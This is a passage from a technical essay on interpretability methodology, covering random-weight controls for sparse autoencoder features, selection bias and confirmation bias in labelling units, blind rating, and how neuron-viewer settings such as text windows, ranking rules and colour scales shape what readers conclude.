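- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of every token gets a fresh random vector as its embedding.

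They sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model write labels from the top examples, and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The noise control stayed near chance, which shows that the procedure doesn't give high scores to just anything.

The paper's title overstates its results. Heap and colleagues report that random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low, and that the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had also found in 2023 that automated scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one. With 100 features per SAE, a modest difference between averages could also be missed. But the scores are clearly insensitive to some large differences. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues deliberately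 trained a poor SAE that had few features and could use only four at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse, yet its interpretability scores were about the same.

The top examples suggest that features in the random networks respond to individual tokens. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, a feature in layer 12 has three top examples that share the token "trainers" but no meaning: trainers at a tennis club, simulators known as task trainers, and Asics trainers. A feature from a version with random weights responds to the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Another responds to "Stark" in Starkville, "Stark Raving Solutions" and Tony Stark. Except in the noise control, a token starts with the same embedding each time it occurs, and random layers evidently preserve enough of that embedding for an SAE to find.

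Heap and colleagues offer a more general explanation. Suppose that the input is already a sparse combination of many features, x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are directions, most entries of z are zero and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The result is a sparse combination of the same features, but with new directions. An SAE can therefore find structure in it even if the network has learned none. Because networks also have nonlinear operations, Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and word vectors through small random networks. The outputs were sometimes easier to describe sparsely than the inputs. Random networks may preserve the sparse structure of language, add sparse structure of their own, or both. The paper does not determine which matters more.

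The explanation depends on the kind of data. In language, most words and many concepts are rare, so a sparse description tends to pick them out. Heap and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained transformers than from random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, needn't correspond to anything sparse in the record of a game.

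### Measures that do separate trained from random

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that separates the two. For each feature they calculated the share p_t of its total activation that falls on token t in the top examples, and then the entropy:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

A feature has an entropy of 0 if it activates only on "trainers", and 2 if it divides its activation equally among four tokens. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, while in the random models it stayed low. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful either. Features with both high entropy and a good label, which respond to many different tokens in a way that a description can predict, appeared in the trained model but not in the random ones.

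*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) studied raw coordinates in three language models and reported a much clearer contrast. It applied the same search for features to trained models and to versions with random weights.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random | Random version: features at 0.75 or above | Random version: features found by open-ended search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 | 0 of 200 |
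| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 | 0 of 200 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 | 1 of 200 |

The single feature from the open-ended search responds to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have nothing obvious in common. The two studies define success differently, so this result only seems to contradict Heap and colleagues. In the search, a feature counts only if it responds to different tokens with related meanings. A random network starts from the same vector each time "cat" appears, but nothing makes it treat "cat" and "kitten" alike. The study used one random initialisation per model, so it doesn't show how much the figures would vary across initialisations.

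Another way to tell the features of trained and random networks apart is to train several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting values and see which features reappear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared a trained GPT-2 with a random one. Features of the random model could also get high detection scores, but they did not recur from one SAE to the next. This is hard to reconcile with the single-token features that Heap and colleagues describe, since one would expect every SAE to find a feature for a common token. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with fewer features must combine or omit some of them, and different runs may combine or omit different ones.

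### Random parts in SAEs on trained models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but made parts of the SAE random. Some SAEs had a fixed random encoder, and others had a fixed random decoder, the part that holds the feature directions. In a third kind, which they call soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

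Korznikov and colleagues scored labels for 200 features of each SAE on Gemma-2-2B by having a language model judge 100 texts per feature, half of which activated the feature. Guessing would score 0.5. In the paper's summary, fully trained SAEs averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.87. From this, they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures can't show that a decomposition is meaningful.

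The soft-frozen SAE is a poor stand-in for a random direction, however. Its encoder is free to learn, and the encoder alone decides which texts become top examples. The restriction on the decoder is also looser than it sounds. If r is the random starting direction and f is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1, then

w = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

also has length 1 and satisfies the limit. Its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random decoder has practically no chance of matching a given concept closely, which is true, but every decoder direction can still turn a good part of the way towards one.

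The SAE with a random encoder is much closer to a suitable control for top examples, because each feature activates according to a random projection of the model's activations. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, which is more than one might expect from random projections but far below the results for trained SAEs. The test includes weak as well as strong activations, and random directions do worse across the whole range than at the top alone, as in AlexNet.

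The gaps in the paper's other comparisons are also smaller than one might hope. One test had a classifier recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single feature. On Gemma, trained SAEs scored 0.72 and those with a fixed random decoder 0.69. *SAEBench* (2025), the benchmark behind this test, reports 0.65 for classifiers that use the model's raw coordinates in the same layer. If the figures are comparable, the difference of 0.03 is a substantial part of what an SAE adds. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on this test, and in 20 of 30 on a test of editing the model's factual answers. Each comparison used three training runs, so some real differences may have gone undetected. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

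It is also possible to build a control for each feature separately. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, took the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M and gave each a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the answer. A classifier then predicted the sentiment of 4,096 film-review sentences from all 1,024 variables. The statistic for feature j is

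W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

where β_j is the classifier's weight on the feature and β̃_j its weight on the knockoff. A feature that is irrelevant to sentiment should lose to its knockoff as often as it wins. The number of large losses therefore estimates how many large wins are luck. Enkhbayar selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

The method tests whether a feature helps predict sentiment, which is a narrower question than the one in the paper's title. Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature for dates or film titles could have a clear meaning and still fail this test. The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs imitating the features well. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, which fits SAE features only roughly because their activations are never negative and often exactly zero.

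### What each control leaves intact

A control can only rule out explanations that depend on what it randomises.

| Control | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of texts | The choice of texts | The topics of the corpus and the reader's readiness to see patterns |
| Random direction in a trained network | The direction | Everything the layer has learned |
| Network with random weights | All weights | The statistics of the text, and one fixed embedding per token |
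| Random weights with trained embeddings | All other weights | Also the similarities between words that the embeddings have learned |
| Fresh noise for each token | The input vectors | The trained weights, but no link between a token and its vector |

A coherent list for a random direction in a trained network therefore doesn't prove that the pattern is imaginary. If many directions have heads at the top because the network places pictures of heads close together, that closeness is a real property of the network. The control only removes the reason to attribute the pattern to one particular direction. For the same reason, subtracting the rate of coherent lists for random directions from the rate for units would understate how much the network has learned.

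An untrained network shows which patterns can arise without learning, but a trained feature that resembles one of them may still matter to the model. The next word in a text depends partly on the current one, so a feature for "trainers" could help a trained model predict what follows. The only way to settle this is to change the feature's activation in the trained model and measure the effect on its predictions. The same test isn't useful in an untrained network, because its predictions are poor with or without the change.

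## Cherry-picking and confirmation bias

A null control counts coherent lists among all the units in a test, but readers of a paper usually see only a few chosen units. The researcher also decides which of a unit's top examples to print and, after reading them, which label to keep. Each of these choices can make a network look tidier than it is, even if every printed activation is correct. Showing only favourable units or examples is called cherry-picking. Confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits an idea one already has, mainly affects the choice of label.

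### How many showpieces chance supplies

Suppose a researcher searches N units that have no learned meaning, and each has a probability q of yielding a coherent list anyway. The expected number of coherent lists is Nq, and the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^N. The table gives both for 10,000 units.

| Share of meaningless units with a coherent list | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
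|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1,400 | practically 100% |
| 1% | 100 | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 10% |

In the BERT study, both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the sets of ten random sentences. A rate of 0.06% would be enough to fill a figure with six units.

Real networks also contain units that have a meaning. If 500 of a network's 10,000 units have one, and 90% of those produce coherent lists of top-activating examples, there are 450 such lists. If 1% of the other 9,500 units produce coherent lists by chance, they add 95, or 17% of all coherent lists. If 14% do, they add 1,330, or about three quarters of the total.

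Researchers who print only the most striking lists will discard many that look coherent by chance, because eight or nine out of ten random texts seldom share a pattern. This selection doesn't filter out lists that are coherent because the network places similar inputs close together. In BERT, the patterns found for random directions fit as many of the top ten sentences as the patterns found for neurons.

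Choosing which examples to print can have a similar effect within a single list. If five of a unit's top 20 texts are about bridges, a figure that prints only those five makes the unit appear to respond specifically to bridges. Five texts drawn at random from the 20 would all be about bridges only once in 15,504 draws, on average.

Choosing a label after seeing the texts also makes accidental matches more likely. Suppose each topic makes up 5% of the corpus, and a label counts if it fits at least three texts, the threshold Geva and colleagues used. A topic named in advance will meet that threshold in a set of ten random texts 1.2% of the time. A reader who can choose among 20 independent topics after seeing the texts will find one that meets it about 21% of the time. Over 10,000 meaningless units, that is about 2,100 accidental labels instead of 115.

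### Readable cells in a recurrent network

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. These networks read text in order and carry a memory forward. In the LSTM, the type the paper examines most closely, this memory consists of cells that each hold one number. One cell is high at the start of a line and declines until the line ends, so it acts as a counter of line length. Others switch on inside quotation marks, comments or the conditions of "if" statements, and one rises with the depth of the code's indentation.

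Karpathy and colleagues printed passages in which the colour of each character shows a cell's value. This is more informative than a list of top examples because it also shows where the cell is off. But they introduce the cells as "several examples" and don't say how many they looked through. Karpathy has estimated that about 5% of cells have a readable function. In a network with 1,000 cells, that would be 50, which is enough to fill a figure without showing any of the other 950.

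The selection doesn't undermine the paper's main claim, which is that such cells exist. An LSTM can in principle keep track of quotation marks, but as far as Karpathy and colleagues knew, nobody had shown one doing so on real text. There was also reason to doubt that training would produce such a cell, since the training signal reached back only 100 characters. The quotation cell nevertheless kept track of passages of about 230 characters. One such cell is enough to show that training can produce them. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for exploring such networks, says carefully that "selected cells can model clear events". Karpathy and colleagues go a little further in their introduction, claiming that the cells "robustly identify" such patterns. Supporting that claim would take a count over the whole book, for instance of how many quotations the cell misses.

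Even a claim that a meaningful unit exists is safe only if Nq, the expected number of accidental matches among the units searched, is far below 1. Suppose a printed passage gives a cell 20 independent chances to be on or off, and a meaningless cell gets each one right half the time. The probability of a perfect match is 1/2^20, or about one in a million, so a search of 10,000 cells would find an accidental match only about 1% of the time. With eight chances, 10,000 cells would produce about 39 perfect matches.

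In 2011, Le and colleagues compared their face neuron with the best neuron in the untrained network. Both neurons had been picked from many, so the comparison allowed for the advantage that selection gives.

### The monarch butterfly unit

A list of examples can also mislead when a fixed rule selects them. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2014 that object detectors emerge in networks trained to recognise scenes. One of their criteria was that more than 75% of a unit's top 60 images show the same thing. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) checked what this criterion implies about the remaining images, using 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly and 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers.

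Monarch butterflies appear in 59 of one unit's top 60 images, which makes the unit look like a perfect monarch detector, but the collection contains 1,241 monarch images. The other 1,182 rank below the top 60, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all. If the unit were used as a detector with its threshold at the sixtieth image's activation, it would detect 5% of the monarchs.

A lower threshold finds more monarchs but lets in other images. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness:

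informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Recall is the share of monarchs above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The unit scores 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above this threshold are not monarchs. Their other figures imply a slightly lower share. With 72 monarchs at zero, recall is at most 94%, so a score of 0.82 leaves at most 12% of the other images above the threshold. At these limits, about 88,000 other images and 1,169 monarchs are above the threshold, so 98.7% of the images there are not monarchs.

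The figure looks bad partly because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the collection, so even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms. In a collection with equal numbers of monarchs and other images, at least 88% of the images above the same threshold would be monarchs. The unit therefore carries a good deal of information about monarchs, but it isn't enough on its own to pick them out of a large collection. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other things. The top 60 images aren't enough to tell whether the unit responds to such a feature or to the butterfly itself.

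They found no unit that did much better. The best unit by a stricter test, also one for monarchs, ranks only 8% of monarch images above every other image. Three units in other networks with the highest Network Dissection scores for buses all failed the 75% criterion.

The choice of measure gives researchers another way to arrive at a clean story. One common measure compares the mean activation on a class, μ₁, with the mean on everything else, μ₂:

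selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A score of 0.9 means that the class activates the unit 19 times as strongly as the other classes do on average. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 for some class. Only 14 had a single class filling more than 90% of their 60 most activating images. Someone could therefore support or dispute the claim that the layer is full of specialised units by choosing which number to report.

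An earlier paper had printed a lighthouse-like image optimised to activate a unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Gale and colleagues also tested how typical such recognisable images are. They generated 100 images in the same way for each of the layer's 256 units and for 2,048 random units in the next layer. Five or six paid volunteers judged whether each set of 100 had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for 4.3% of the units in the convolutional layer and 3.1% in the next. If every viewer had said yes at random at the overall rate of about 21%, slightly under 1% of the units would have reached that level. Units like the lighthouse one do exist, but they are much rarer than a reader who has seen only that image would expect.

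### Reading with an answer in mind

Researchers who expect a certain meaning may find it because they expect it. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, raise this concern about their own work. They looked for the directions along which the activations in an image network vary most, generated images for points along each direction, and judged by eye which visual property changed. An earlier study of the same network had led them to expect seven properties, such as the angle of an edge or the contrast between green and red. They saw all seven in both layers they examined when they used one method for finding the directions, but only five in one layer and six in the other when they used a second method.

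Dey and colleagues point out that people are more likely to notice a change they have hypothesised. They also chose their method by checking which variants recovered the seven properties they expected. They printed the images behind each interpretation so readers could judge for themselves.

Their better safeguard was to test four methods on artificial filters whose properties they already knew. They built 28 filters that differ only in frequency, angle and phase. They identified all three properties with one method, two with another and none with the remaining two. If they had just been seeing what they expected, they would have seen it with every method. They could have measured the bias more directly by adding to the list a few properties that the filters don't have, and counting how often someone reported seeing them without knowing which ones had been added.

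Readers can also easily make a label fit by widening it. A reader who has called a unit "song titles" finds a film title among the top examples and changes the label to "titles of works", then finds a line of dialogue and changes it to "text in quotation marks". Each new label fits the list at least as well as the one before, so the fit can't show that a change was a mistake. One partial protection is to write the label from half of the top examples and count how many of the other half it covers. This catches labels tailored to particular examples but doesn't test them on inputs that activate the unit less.

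### Leavitt and Morcos on pictures of single units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that pictures of single units encourage claims that nobody seriously tests. They note that a network's activations lie in a space with too many dimensions to imagine easily, so people turn to something simpler, such as one neuron and the images that activate it most. But intuitions about simple cases can fail in complicated ones. In one dimension, most draws from a standard normal distribution lie near its centre. In n dimensions, a draw typically lies about √n from the centre. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, that distance is about 100 and practically never below 95.

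The input that activates a neuron most strongly needn't look like the inputs that normally activate it. Ferenc Huszár gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of random noise. Its optimal input may be a plain grey square, even though the dataset images it responds to most look like static. This can happen if the neuron's activation follows the probability density of the noise, which is highest at the centre of the distribution, where the image is plain grey and samples almost never fall.

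Leavitt and Morcos next argue that a striking picture creates a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. They compare looking at such pictures to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in an inkblot. People who have that feeling can easily assume, without checking, that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a clearly bounded part of the network's task, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

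The evidence on whether a neuron handles a bounded part of the task is mixed. A 2018 study by Morcos and others switched off units in image networks and found that units selective for one class of image were no more important than the rest. In language networks, another team found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. Yet removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" barely affected its network's ability to detect sentiment. Removing a unit from a trained network is a limited test because the rest of the network learned with that unit present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. They found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance.

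These results are evidence against naming a neuron after a class and assuming the network needs it to recognise that class. They are less relevant to neurons that represent something other than a class. A curve detector, for example, will respond to wheels, plates and faces, so its class selectivity is low, but the network may still depend on it.

From these premises, Leavitt and Morcos conclude that the usual claims are too weak. The statement that some image strongly activates a neuron is falsifiable, but a result that contradicts it would hardly ever occur. To show what a stronger claim looks like, they improve a bad one step by step:

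- "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" could mean anything.
- If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons. This rules something out, but some selective neurons may turn up by chance.
- If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower it. This predicts the effect of an experiment.
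- Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and more so the more selective the neurons are. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing a curve direction that spans several neurons should do more damage than removing single ones.

The criticism that claims about units are unfalsifiable applies to some claims more than others. A network has a finite number of units, so checking every unit could disprove the claim that it contains a quotation detector. That claim is unfalsifiable only if the person making it can decide after the check what counts as a quotation detector.

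*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that methods that intervene on a network come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, though it describes these methods' hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that a claim is useful for finding faults in a model only if it has a stable unit, predictable effects when someone changes that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. Researchers can still cherry-pick interventions, for example by amplifying a unit at 20 different strengths and reporting only the one that worked.

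### Random samples and blind ratings

The simplest remedy for a biased choice of units is to draw them at random. A random sample of 100 units estimates the share with readable lists of top-activating examples to within about ten percentage points, whether the network has a thousand units or ten million.

A random sample doesn't prevent a reader from seeing patterns that aren't there, so Elhage and colleagues combined random selection with blind rating in 2022. They wanted to know whether a new activation function, SoLU, made the feed-forward neurons of a transformer easier to interpret. It multiplies each number in the layer by a weight that depends on all the others:

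SoLU(x)_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

If a layer has just two neurons, with inputs 4 and 1, the outputs are about 3.8 and 0.05, so the weaker neuron's output is almost zero. Inputs of 4 and 4 give only 2 and 2, so the function discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. In the blind experiments, a significantly larger share of neurons seemed to match an understandable concept "on quick investigation" with this function than with the usual one. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, infers from the paper's appendix that there were three evaluators and calls for repeating the experiments with a larger sample. Three is a small number of evaluators, given that one annotator in the BERT study reported nearly three times as many patterns as another.

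A short calculation shows what blinding can correct. Let r be the true share of meaningful neurons, h the chance that a rater recognises one, and f the chance that the rater sees a meaning in a meaningless neuron. The share that the rater reports is

s = h r + f (1 − r)

and for two networks with true shares r₁ and r₂, the reported shares differ by

s₁ − s₂ = (h − f)(r₁ − r₂)

A rater who sees too many patterns will understate the difference between the two networks but can't create one, as long as h and f are the same for both. Blinding helps to keep them the same, because a rater who doesn't know which network a neuron comes from can't be more generous to the favoured one. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, true shares of 50% and 30% would appear as 60% and 48%. The rater would rank the networks correctly but report too high a share for both. The SoLU experiments are therefore better evidence that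 the new function helped than of how many neurons have a clear meaning.

Bricken and colleagues also used blind ratings in 2023, this time to compare SAE features with neurons. They put all the features online, so readers can look beyond the ones in the article.

Templeton and colleagues kept their showcased features separate from their claims about features in general. They present the Golden Gate Bridge feature and three others only to show that interpretable features exist. For each of the four, the language model Claude 3 Opus rated texts that activate the feature on a scale from 0, where the label is irrelevant to the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the activating part. They chose features with simple meanings partly because such ratings are more reliable for simple features. This is sensible, but it means the most careful checks cover the features that needed checking least.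 To find out how interpretable features are in general, they analysed a random sample separately and compared features with neurons using automated interpretability.

The paper also prints a selection from each feature's top 20 examples and links to a larger, random sample of the feature's activations, so readers can check the choice. The share of features that are interpretable depends on whether "dead" features are counted. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the 34 million features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, so they have no examples to read.

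In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a small add-on that improves a language model's reasoning. For each weight matrix it adapts, the add-on reads one direction and writes to another, which gives 448 units in all. They also trained an SAE on the activations of these units. The appendix shows three of the units and four of the SAE features, labels each set "cherry-picked", and links to a full dashboard for the units. A language model rated 22% of the units and 62% of the SAE features as "cleanly monosemantic", meaning that each has one clear meaning. If these ratings are right, three units chosen at random would all be clean only about 1% of the time, and four SAE features about 15%.

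The ratings themselves have less protection against bias. In a single answer, the language model labelled a unit from up to 64 of its top contexts and judged how well those contexts fitted the label. Its instructions included the sentence "Features should have a clear, singular explanation and should be monosemantic", along with a request to note exceptions. It may well have rated too many units as clean. The gap between 62% and 22% is more trustworthy than either figure, provided the model was equally lenient with both kinds of unit. Ward and colleagues suspect that these automated labels often miss a feature's true role. They also disclose that their attempts to show that the directions affect the model's output were inconclusive.

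Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they collect the data, would restrict how they choose units, examples and labels. The plan could state how many units they will search, how they will sample the ones they print, which positions in each list of examples they will show, and how many misses will count against a label. This is difficult in exploratory work, where nobody yet knows what to look for. Researchers can instead split the units randomly in half, explore one half freely, write down their criteria for a readable unit, and then report how many units in the other half meet them.

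## What neuron viewers show and what they cut

A neuron viewer is a website with a page for each unit, usually showing the unit's top examples with the activating tokens in colour. It lets readers look beyond the examples in a paper, but its settings determine how much text the model processes at once, how much of that text appears on the page, and which activations qualify for the list of examples.

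### The main viewers

*DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) gives Neuroscope's settings, including a maximum text length of 1,024 tokens, but Gerstner and Schütze put that length at 2,048. OpenAI built its viewer to accompany the labels that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) produced for GPT-2's neurons with GPT-4 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Neuronpedia is a large site that mainly covers SAE features. *From Input to Output* (2026) reports the settings behind its pages for Gemma-2-2B. Neuronpedia also describes its label writers, which are fixed procedures for having a language model label a unit. Two of them are *np_max-act* and *np_max-act-logits*. The second adds the ten tokens that the unit promotes most.

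| Viewer | Length of text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | 1,024 tokens, displayed whole | The 20 highest for each neuron |
| OpenAI's viewer for GPT-2 | 64-token excerpts | The highest, and in a later version other parts of the range |
| Neuronpedia | The model reads 128 tokens; the two label writers see 24 around the peak | The label writers see the highest |
| Anthropic's feature dashboards | Short excerpts | Grouped by activation interval |
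| GLUScope | The model reads up to 1,024 tokens; the page stops two tokens after the peak | The 16 highest for each combination of signs |

Neuroscope shows 20 sequences of 1,024 tokens for each neuron, which gives the reader plenty of context but comes to roughly 15,000 words. Twenty excerpts of 24 tokens fit on a single page.

Lists of the same length can also differ in how extreme their examples are. For some models, Neuroscope searched nine billion tokens of web text, so its top 20 sequences are about one in every 440,000. Neuronpedia's pages for Gemma-2-2B draw on 36,864 texts, or 4.7 million tokens, so the top 20 would be one in every 1,800.

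Viewers that show weaker activations can divide the range in different ways. Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 tokens, with 900 activations below 1, 90 between 1 and 5, and ten between 5 and 10. In a viewer with ten intervals of equal width, half the intervals cover activations above 5. In a viewer with ten groups of 100 tokens each, nine groups contain only activations below 1, and 90 of the 100 activations in the top group are below 5. An example from "the top tenth" would therefore be very strong in the first viewer and probably moderate in the second.

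### Cutting the input and cutting the display

A neuron viewer can lose context because the model was given only a short text, or because the page shows only part of what the model was given. "Context window" can refer to either length, so here "input window" means the text given to the model and "display window" means the text shown on the page.

Suppose a unit responds to something that occurred d tokens earlier, and the input window is n tokens long. The first d positions in the window have no token that far back, so the share of positions where the unit could respond is

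max(0, 1 − d/n)

| Distance to the trigger | n = 64 | n = 128 | n = 256 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 69% | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 0% | 22% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

Suppose a unit's activation reaches 9 on a surname if the text last mentioned that person at least 100 tokens earlier, and 2 on any other surname. With an input window of 64 tokens, every top example is a surname with an activation of 2, and a reader will label the unit "surnames". Reading the list more carefully won't help, because the unit never reached 9 on these inputs.

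Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on the size of this effect in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens of web text and recorded the activations of an SAE with about 131,000 features. With an input window of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never activated, compared with 5% at 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE.

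The corpus mattered even more. On text from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% of features stayed inactive with the same 256-token window. Most of the features that were inactive on the short web texts can therefore activate within 256 tokens, given suitable text. They may still need longer text to reach their highest activations, which a count of inactive features doesn't measure.

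Cutting the displayed text leads to a different mistake. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens of a courtroom transcript, and a unit activates on "Yes" when a witness answers a lawyer. If the page shows only "Yes, on Tuesday", "Yes, the blue one" and "Yes, I think so", a reader will label the unit "affirmative answers", even though it doesn't activate on "Yes" in a novel. The activations are correct here, so displaying more of the text is enough to show what activates the unit.

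The two cuts can also combine. For Gemma-2-2B on Neuronpedia, the model reads 128 tokens and the label writer then sees 24 of them.

Running the model on an excerpt alone tests whether the excerpt contains the cause of a peak. If the activation falls from 9 to 1, something outside the excerpt contributed to the peak. Repeating the test with longer excerpts finds the shortest one that preserves most of the activation. Shortening a text can put a new token at its start, where activations are often unusual, so each excerpt should begin with the original opening token or the model's usual start marker. *DeepDecipher* includes a related method called Neuron to Graph, which replaces the tokens before a peak to find out which of them the activation depends on.

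### Why text after the peak cannot be the cause

GPT-2, Gemma and most other language models that generate text read from left to right. At each layer, the vector for position t depends only on the vectors at position t and earlier:

h_t(layer l) = F(h_1(layer l − 1), …, h_t(layer l − 1))

Before the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position. After the first layer, the vector at position t can depend on tokens 1 to t, and further layers never add a later one. Changing the text after position t therefore leaves every activation at t as it was. (This does not apply to BERT, which reads in both directions.)

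When an excerpt continues past the peak, readers can easily forget that the later text didn't affect the peak activation. If a unit peaks on "once" in "once again", the word "again" didn't activate it. The later text may still be informative, because a unit may help to predict what comes next. GLUScope keeps two tokens after the peak, which is enough to show the next word.

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in its instructions for a language model that judges labels. For example, if a feature peaks on a digit just before two closing brackets, the judge should reject the label "closing parenthesis" unless the wording makes clear that the token comes before the brackets. But the paper's excerpts extend up to 18 tokens on each side of the peak, so nearly half of a full excerpt can't have affected the activation. Ending a 24-token excerpt two tokens after the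 peak, instead of centring it on the peak, increases the number of tokens before the peak from about 12 to 21.

### Ranking rules and duplicate texts

Text length affects how much a ranking by highest activation differs from a ranking by mean activation. A single activation of 9 adds 0.14 to the mean of a 64-token text but only 0.009 to the mean of a 1,024-token text. Ranked by the mean, a text in which the unit stays at 0.1 throughout would fall below a text with only that one activation if both were 64 tokens long, but above it if both were 1,024.

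Ranking texts by their maximum activation favors long texts. If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a high activation, a 64-token text has a 6% chance of containing one, and a 1,024-token text has a 64% chance. When a corpus contains texts of mixed lengths, the top examples will therefore be mostly long ones.

Averaging may be better for properties of whole passages. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged a model's activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE to reconstruct the averages. A language model judged that the resulting features described a turn's high-level characteristics more completely than ordinary per-token features did. They compared two kinds of SAE, so the result doesn't settle which rule a viewer should use to rank texts for an existing unit.

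Duplicates can fill a list under either rule. Web text and code contain many copies of the same licences, notices and articles, and identical texts produce identical activations. If copies of one notice occupy 15 of 20 places, the reader sees at most six different texts and may mistake the notice's wording for the unit's meaning. GLUScope admits each document only once per list but doesn't exclude copies of its text in other documents. Meng and colleagues removed excerpts that differed only in capital letters or spacing and kept up to 12 for each feature. This filter would still admit copies of a copyright notice that differ only in the year.

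Removing duplicate texts without reporting it also loses information. If a unit responds only to one notice, the remaining places in the list go to texts with lower activations, which may have nothing in common with the notice. A viewer can keep this information by showing each text once with its number of copies.

### Colour scales and negative activations

Many displays show a token's activation as a shade of colour. If the viewer scales the colours separately for each excerpt, the strongest token always has the darkest shade, whether its activation is 9 or 0.5, so weak examples look as convincing as strong ones. Meng and colleagues' marking is also relative to the excerpt. It highlights every token that reaches 60% of the excerpt's maximum, so it marks an activation of 0.3 when the maximum is 0.5 but not an activation of 5 when the maximum is 9.

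A single colour scale for the whole unit corrects this, but makes weak activations almost invisible. Printing the activation strength as a number beside the excerpt solves both problems, though it may not help a language model much. When Paulo and colleagues gave their label-writing model the activation strengths, the median score on fuzzing, the test with marked tokens, rose only from 0.75 to 0.76.

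Negative activations need separate lists, and even these aren't enough for gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two factors. For the OLMo neuron that promotes "again", the activation ranges from −5.12 to 3.48 and is negative on most tokens, since 67.7% of its activations combine a positive first factor with a negative second one. The strongest of these tend to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". A viewer that displayed only positive activations would omit this pattern.

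Adding a list of the most negative activations would reveal the adverbs but not the connection with "again". That connection appears only where both factors are negative, and there the activation never exceeds 1.58. Within each combination of signs, GLUScope also ranks the texts by each factor and by an intermediate value, so a full page has 16 lists of 16 examples. The website covers only a few selected neurons, partly because nobody can read such pages for every neuron.

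### Outliers and fragments of words

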